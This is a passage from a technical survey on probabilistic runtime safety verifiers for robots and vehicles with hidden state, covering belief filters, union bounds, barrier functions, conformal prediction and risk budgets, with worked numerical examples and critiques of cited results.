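If an alarm suggests that the model is wrong, the recoverable set may be wrong too, because it may have been computed from the same model. If the road has less grip than the model allows, braking may no longer be enough to recover. The verifier therefore has to raise the alarm while the fallback controller still has some margin.

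### Becoming less certain instead of stopping

A verifier can respond more gradually by treating its confidence in the model as another hidden state. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for a small drone that flies around a walking person. In the drone's model, the person is heading for a known goal, and each movement u has a probability proportional to exp(β·Q(u)), where Q measures how well the movement serves the goal and β is the confidence. With a high β, the predicted path is almost direct, while β = 0 makes all movements equally likely. The program keeps a belief over about ten values of β and updates it after every movement.

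Suppose going straight has a Q of 0 and stepping aside a Q of −1, and the drone assigns probability 0.9 to β = 5 and 0.1 to β = 0.1. Stepping aside has probability 0.0067 if β = 5 and 0.475 if β = 0.1. If the person steps aside once, the probability of low confidence (β = 0.1) rises from 0.1 to 0.89, and the predicted probability of another step aside rises from 0.05 to 0.42, so the drone keeps a greater distance. In one of the researchers' examples, a person walks around a coffee spill that the model does not include, and the drone's predictions spread out even though it never learns about the spill.

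This method needs no list of possible explanations, but it can respond only after the person has done something unexpected. The same is true of Cao and Bansal's adaptive latent filter.

### Faults that leave the readings unchanged

Suppose a car's brakes have failed but the driver has not used them since. The wheel sensors, camera and slip alarm give the same readings as in a healthy car. No test of those readings can tell the two cases apart, so a test with a false-alarm probability of 0.01 detects the fault with probability at most 0.01. The designer needs another sensor or a safe test action, such as braking briefly.

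A posterior over models can at least give the possibility some weight. Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider two theories, one about whether harm occurs and one about whether a recording device reports it. As long as the device works, both predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights never changes. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block an action that is dangerous under one of them. The same would apply to failed brakes if the designer had included them.

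Prior weight therefore protects against a listed fault even if the readings do not reveal it, whereas a runtime test can detect an unlisted fault only if the fault changes the readings. Neither approach covers an unlisted fault that leaves the readings unchanged. Bengio and colleagues (2024) hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations instead of a complete true theory. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) notes that tests can show that a model is wrong but never that it is right.

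### Evidence that a model is good enough

A verifier's model only has to give accurate enough exit probabilities for the actions the verifier judges. A designer can test this by comparing the estimates with what happens. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that checking a filter against the true state requires a simulation or an external measuring system. A simulation built from the verifier's model cannot reveal a variable that the model omits, so the most useful evidence comes from real trials with independent instruments, such as a test track where engineers measure the grip directly.

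In such trials, the designer could group the proposed actions by their estimated exit probability and count how often the car would have left the recoverable set. The 3/N bound from sampling applies too, so 3,000 independent trials of admitted actions without an exit would put their average risk below 0.001. That figure would hold only for the mix of conditions in the trials, so the designer should also report results for dangerous conditions separately and introduce faults. For example, the designer could cut the wire to the slip alarm and see within seconds whether the verifier starts to block the action. The designer would have to repeat the trials after each update of the learned controller, as with the calibration of a conformal shield.

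## Does checking each action keep a whole run safe?

A risk threshold limits the exit probability of one action, but a run contains many actions. At ten checks a second, the verifier checks 36,000 actions in an hour. Even with a threshold of one in a million, it can permit a total risk of 36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036 for the hour, or 3.6 percent.

### How small risks add up

The calculation uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a car starts in the recoverable set R. Let h_t be the history of actions and readings up to step t, and ε the risk threshold. If the verifier admits action a_t, then

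Pr(car leaves R at step t | h_t) ≤ exit(a_t) ≤ ε.

Averaging over all histories gives the same limit for step t as a whole, and adding up T steps gives

Pr(car leaves R within T steps) ≤ Tε.

Blocked actions add nothing to the sum if the fallback controller always keeps a recoverable car recoverable. If the fallback succeeds only with a stated probability, as in a probabilistically controlled invariant set, its risk of failure must be added to the sum.

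The bound of 0.036 holds even if the steps are not independent. If they are independent, the risk for the hour is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^36,000 = 0.0354, so the bound is nearly exact. The bound can be far too high when the risk at every step has the same hidden cause. Suppose a motor has a permanent defect with probability 0.0001, and only a defective motor can take the car out of R, with probability 0.01 per step. The exit probability starts at one in a million per step, and adding that up over 36,000 steps again gives 0.036. But the true risk cannot exceed 0.0001, the probability that the motor is defective, however long the car drives.

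Checking time grows quickly as the target gets stricter. To keep the risk for the hour below 0.001, the threshold for each action must be about 0.000000028. By the 3/N rule, certifying one action would take about 108 million independent samples, or 108 seconds at a microsecond each.

The first inequality above also requires the exact belief under a correct model. If the approximate belief is at total variation distance d from the exact one, the true exit probability of an admitted action can be as high as ε + d. With an average distance of d̄, the bound for the run becomes T(ε + d̄). A small average distance is enough for this bound, though not to protect a single verdict, but it must be tiny. An average of 0.00001 raises the bound for the hour from 0.036 to 0.396. For the best grouping in Boyen and Koller's motorway test, the average distance could be as high as 0.017, which would push the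 bound past 1 after 59 steps, or about six seconds. The average must also be taken over the histories that the current learned controller produces, including any it reaches by exploiting the verifier's errors.

### A fallback controller that cannot see the state

The union bound assumes that the fallback controller can save the car from every state in R. But the fallback controller has the same sensors as the verifier. Suppose the car is too close to an obstacle to stop and must steer around it, but only one side is free and the sensors don't show which. A controller with access to the true state would steer to the free side, so both possible states are in R if R was computed as though the state were visible. An action that leads to this situation then has an exit probability of zero, even though the real fallback controller has to guess and crashes with probability 0.5.

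Let W_π(s) be the probability that policy π keeps the car safe from state s. Then

Σ_s b(s) · max_π W_π(s) ≥ max_π Σ_s b(s) · W_π(s).

In the example, the left side is 1 because the controller may choose a different policy for each state, and the right side is 0.5 because it must choose one policy for the whole belief. A recoverable set computed for visible states corresponds to the left side, but the right side applies to the real machine, whose state is hidden.

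Fixing the fallback rule in advance, for example as full braking, closes this gap but shrinks the recoverable set, because the fallback can no longer steer the car around obstacles. If the rule is not fixed, the designer needs a recoverable set of beliefs, like the one Paudel and Borquez computed for Gaussian errors.

Stopping can also be unsafe. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, simulated a robot that can locate itself only by bumping into walls. Random disturbances of size 0.04 move the robot even when it isn't trying to move, and after 100 seconds it has typically drifted by 0.4 in each direction. Without readings to correct the belief, the probability that the robot is in a forbidden area can rise. Vahs and colleagues argue that such a robot must gather information, because with too much uncertainty it can't guarantee that it will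 stay safe or reach its goal.

### Proving in advance that the belief stays safe

Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Control Theory Meets POMDPs*, treat the belief itself as the state of a system, with actions and readings as inputs. They call a belief unsafe if it gives the unsafe states a total probability above λ at a chosen time τ. A barrier certificate is a function B(t, b) of time and belief with these properties:

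- B is negative for every possible belief at the start.
- B is positive for every unsafe belief at time τ.
- No action and no reading can increase B from one step to the next.

B then stays negative, so the belief cannot be unsafe at time τ. To find B, the program searches for polynomials and proves each inequality by writing an expression as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. The Bayes filter suits this method because its update is a ratio of two linear functions of the belief. If there are many actions, the program can search for a separate certificate for each one in parallel.

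The proof covers every sequence of readings, however improbable, so it is very strict. On the icy road, two alarms in a row raise the probability of ice to 0.859, so no certificate can exist for λ = 0.5 at the second step. Averaged over all readings, the probability of ice at that step is only 0.13. The certificate also bounds the probability of being unsafe at one time, rather than the probability of a violation at any point in the run, and it provides no way to correct a dangerous action.

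### Correcting the proposed action

Barrier functions can also work during operation. Let h be a safety margin, such as a robot's distance from a wall minus the required distance. The barrier condition is

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. With a margin of 0.5 metres and γ equal to 1 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 0.5 metres per second. As the robot gets closer, the limit falls towards zero, so the robot never crosses the line.

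The verifier then solves a quadratic program to find the action u that meets the barrier condition with the smallest squared difference from the proposed action. If the learned controller proposes to approach the wall at 0.8 metres per second, the verifier reduces the speed to 0.5. It leaves a proposal of 0.3 unchanged.

When the state is hidden, h has to measure the margin of a belief, as in the filter tests of Walia and colleagues. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, extend this to an unknown number of moving objects, which may enter or leave the robot's view. Their filter does not track each object separately. Its particles describe how many objects to expect in any region, and it assumes that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of objects in the region too close to the robot is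 Λ, that region is empty with probability e^(−Λ). To keep the risk at or below τ, the robot needs

Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ)).

For τ = 0.05, the limit is 0.051 objects. Suppose 3,000 particles represent four expected objects, so each particle counts as 0.00133 objects. Up to 38 particles may lie in the dangerous region. The barrier function ignores the 38 particles with the smallest margins and uses a smoothed minimum of the others' margins.

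The barrier condition keeps the risk within its limit between readings, while the particles move continuously, but a new reading can make the risk jump. Han and colleagues therefore enforce a stricter limit between readings. If the stricter limit is 0.01 and the real limit is 0.05, a reading can add up to 0.041 expected objects to the dangerous region without breaking the real limit. An object that comes into view nearby can add far more. The controller also does not ensure that the risk returns to the stricter limit before the next reading.

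In one simulated task, a robot had to keep four moving objects in view. It lost sight of at least one object in 5 of 100 runs at a risk level of 0.2, and in none at 0.01. A barrier function that used only the mean position of each cluster of particles failed in 49 runs, and one that used only the most heavily weighted particle in each cluster failed in 31. This comparison is good evidence for using the whole belief. In three obstacle-avoidance tasks, the collision rate was at most 1 percent, compared with 19, 24 and 64 percent for an earlier method. But the earlier method treated every obstacle as stationary, so the difference mostly shows the value of estimating speed.

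Han and colleagues also tested the controller on an underwater robot in a tank. A sonar gave readings five times a second, and the controller ran 50 times a second. When another underwater vehicle approached head-on, the robot moved away in time, while the earlier method let it get too close. In another test, an operator steered the robot towards obstacles at about 0.2 metres per second, and the controller kept it clear of wooden slats and a moving vehicle. The researchers do not report how many runs they did. The formal guarantee does not cover the tank tests, because the researchers allowed the program to violate the barrier condition at a high penalty so that it would always return an action.

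Even where the guarantee holds, it limits the risk at each moment separately. A robot that meets 100 objects one after another, with an independent 0.05 risk of a violation each time, has a 0.994 probability of at least one violation. The union bound does not help in continuous time, because even a short run contains infinitely many moments.

### From single moments to a finite run

A run contains infinitely many moments, so Vahs and colleagues check whole stretches of time between readings. Each particle stores the smallest margin it has had since the last reading. If this minimum is not negative, the particle's whole path since then was safe.

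Conformal prediction determines how many of these paths must be safe. With 8,000 particles and a required probability of 0.99, the program selects the 7,921 particles with the largest stored margins and adds a barrier condition for each to the quadratic program. The robot's real path is one more draw from the same distribution as the particles' paths, so it is safe until the next reading with probability at least 0.99.

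Vahs and colleagues state that a run of M intervals, each with a permitted risk of δ, is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)^M. A ten-second run with five readings a second has 50 intervals, so this guarantee is 0.605 for δ = 0.01 and only 0.005 for δ = 0.1. Their proof multiplies probabilities conditioned on the robot having been safe so far, but their result for a single interval is not conditioned on that. The proof of Scarbro and Mangal has a similar gap. The union bound does not need this conditioning and gives 1 − Mδ, which is 0.5 for δ = 0.01 but negative, and therefore uninformative, for δ = 0.1.

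A designer who wants a probability of 0.95 for the whole run needs δ = 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.001. The formula printed in the paper appears to be a misprint, because it would give δ = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.058, and a guarantee of 0.05 instead of 0.95. Longer runs also need more particles, because conformal prediction requires about 1/δ of them. An hour-long run at five readings a second would need about 350,000 particles.

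The guarantee depends on three more assumptions. The particles must be independent samples from the exact belief, which resampling does not provide. The quadratic program must always have a solution. And no reading may turn a safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues did not observe such a jump in their tests, but a reading that warns of sudden danger would cause one.

The safety filter is the last of three layers. The first is a reference controller, which steers towards the goal as if the mean of the belief were the true position. The second uses a learned function that measures how far the belief is from being precise enough, and changes the action so that this value is expected to fall. The safety filter then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier conditions.

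The table gives results from 100 runs per task. In the line task, the robot gets its best readings at the edge of the forbidden area. In the antenna task, it moves in two dimensions and measures only its distance from an antenna. The tree-search planner, which simulates possible actions and readings, is the better of two that the researchers tested.

| Method | Line: reached / safe / both | Antenna: reached / safe / both |
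|---|---|---|
| Tree search, steps of 1 second | 90% / 35% / 35% | Not reported |
| Tree search, steps of 0.1 seconds | 66% / 79% / 56% | 0% / 99% / 0% |
| Reference controller only | 51% / 100% / 51% | 53% / 37% / 33% |
| Reference and safety filter | 51% / 100% / 51% | 5% / 98% / 5% |
| Reference and information gathering | 100% / 3% / 3% | 97% / 41% / 40% |
| All three layers | 99% / 100% / 99% | 95% / 98% / 95% |

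In the antenna task, the safety filter without information gathering kept the robot safe but almost always left it stuck, so a verifier that only blocks or corrects actions can satisfy its guarantee and still prevent the machine from doing its job. The comparison with tree search is less conclusive because its planner limited an expected cost based on distance rather than the probability of a violation, and it used settings from earlier work.

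The robot that located itself by bumping into walls did not move when each interval had to be safe with probability 0.99, so the researchers lowered the requirement to 0.9. Between 87 and 97 percent of its runs were then safe, depending on the settings, although the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 50 intervals was only 0.005. In one case the robot got stuck because a bump had left two possible positions, and moving towards the goal was dangerous from one of them. It got free by switching to the most informative direction after a second without progress, but this rule is unproven.

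Vahs and colleagues then used a real platform that floats on air bearings to imitate a spacecraft whose cameras have failed. The platform had a map but had to find its position by detecting impacts with the walls. A motion-capture system supplied its speed, with noise added. The safety filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles. In one trial, the platform touched the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor and touched the wall again before it reached the repair station. The paper describes individual trials and gives no success rate for the hardware.

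### Safety given what the sensors reported

Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, estimate the probability that a system never enters an unsafe set, given its observations so far. They avoid tracking a belief by bounding two probabilities separately. Let p be an upper bound on the probability that the system produces these observations and also violates safety, and q a lower bound on the probability that it produces the observations. Since

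Pr(violation | observations) = Pr(violation and observations) / Pr(observations),

the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − p/q. With p = 0.002 and q = 0.04, for example, it is at least 0.95.

Before deployment, a program computes a barrier function that bounds the risk of a future violation from each state. After each observation, the program works backwards from the latest time to the start. At every step it averages over the possible next states, and at observation times it sets the value to zero for states outside the observed set. It runs this calculation once to get p and once to get q.

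Improbable observations weaken the bound because any error in p is divided by a small q. If five observations each have a probability of 0.3, their joint probability q is about 0.0024, so a p that is too high by 0.0005 lowers the bound by about 0.2.

Uncertainty about the starting state can weaken the safety guarantee even more. Suppose there are two possible starting states. For the first, the probability of the observations is 0.5, and the probability of the observations together with a violation is 0.01. For the second, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0002. The risk given the observations is 0.02 in both cases. But p has to be the larger joint probability and q the smaller probability of the observations. Both are 0.01, so the guaranteed safety is 1 − 0.01/0.01 = 0.

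On nine benchmark systems, the guaranteed probabilities ranged from 0.158 to 0.813 without observations and from 0.056 to 0.963 after five observations. The bound rose from 0.504 to 0.963 on lotka and fell from 0.704 to 0.124 on descent. Feng and colleagues interpret such changes as adaptation to what the system is doing. But a lower bound can also fall because it has become looser, and readers cannot tell from the number alone which happened.

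After five observations, an update took between 0.21 and 5.62 seconds, too long for a verifier that acts ten times a second. The observations must also be free of error, meaning that each one gives a set that certainly contains the true state. The control policy must be fixed and known, so the method cannot assess an unpredictable learned controller directly. A verifier could apply the method to the fallback controller instead, but the policy in the theorem chooses its action from the true state, which brings back the problem of the hidden obstacle.

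### Risk budgets and planning ahead

A fixed threshold of one in a million blocks an action with a risk of one in 100,000, even if the rest of the journey is almost free of risk. A verifier can instead keep a running total of the exit probabilities of the actions it has allowed, and block any action that would take the total above a budget ρ. The probability of leaving the recoverable set during the run is then at most ρ, by the same argument as for the union bound. A budget of 0.036 would allow 3,600 actions with a risk of one in 100,000. Once the budget is used up, the fallback controller has to finish the run.

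*Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) also limits the risk over a period rather than at one step. Its supervisor estimates the probability of reaching the unsafe set and rejects the unverified controller's action if this probability is above the limit ρ. The fallback controller minimises the same probability, computed backwards from the end of the period, as for a probabilistically controlled invariant set.

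This risk grows with the number of steps, so Zhong and colleagues choose the longest horizon over which the risk from every safe state is at most ρ. If the risk from the worst state were 0.0005 per step and ρ were 0.01, the horizon would be 20 steps, or two seconds at ten steps a second. A longer run would need a new risk budget for each period, and those budgets would add up too. The method uses a grid over the states and assumes that the supervisor can see the true state. If the state were hidden, the calculation would have to cover beliefs about the state, which would make it POMDP planning.

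Planners that search over future beliefs address this harder problem. They simulate actions and sensor readings, update the belief along each branch, and choose an action based on the resulting beliefs. They can therefore choose to touch a wall before entering a corridor when the bumper reading would be useful later. But with nine directions and two possible bumper readings, each step multiplies the number of branches by 18, giving about 1.9 million after five steps. Practical planners therefore sample only a small part of this tree.

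| Approach | What it limits | Main assumptions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or running budget | Risk of leaving R during the run | Exact belief; fallback controller works without seeing the state | One sum over states or particles per action |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Unsafe probability at a chosen time, for all readings | Correct finite model | All before deployment |
| Han and colleagues | Risk at each moment | Accurate belief; small jumps at readings | Under 3 ms on average |
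| Vahs and colleagues | Risk over a finite run | Independent samples from the exact belief; a safe correction always exists; no unsafe jumps | Up to 20 ms at 50 corrections a second |
| Feng and colleagues | Risk of any future violation | Known policy; error-free observations | 0.21 to 5.62 s after five observations |
| Zhong and colleagues | Risk over a finite horizon | Visible state | Grid computed before deployment |
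| Tree search, as tested by Vahs and colleagues | Expected cost over the planning horizon | Accurate model; enough simulated branches | Grows with the horizon and number of branches |

Tree search also makes it hard to choose a time step. In the line task, steps of one second let the planner look far enough ahead to reach the goal in 90 percent of runs, but it stayed safe in only 35 percent. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it could react sooner and stayed safe in 79 percent, but it reached the goal in only 66 percent. Vahs and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by running the safety filter at a higher rate than the layer that gathers information, but this gives up any proof that the layers won't conflict and leave the robot stuck.
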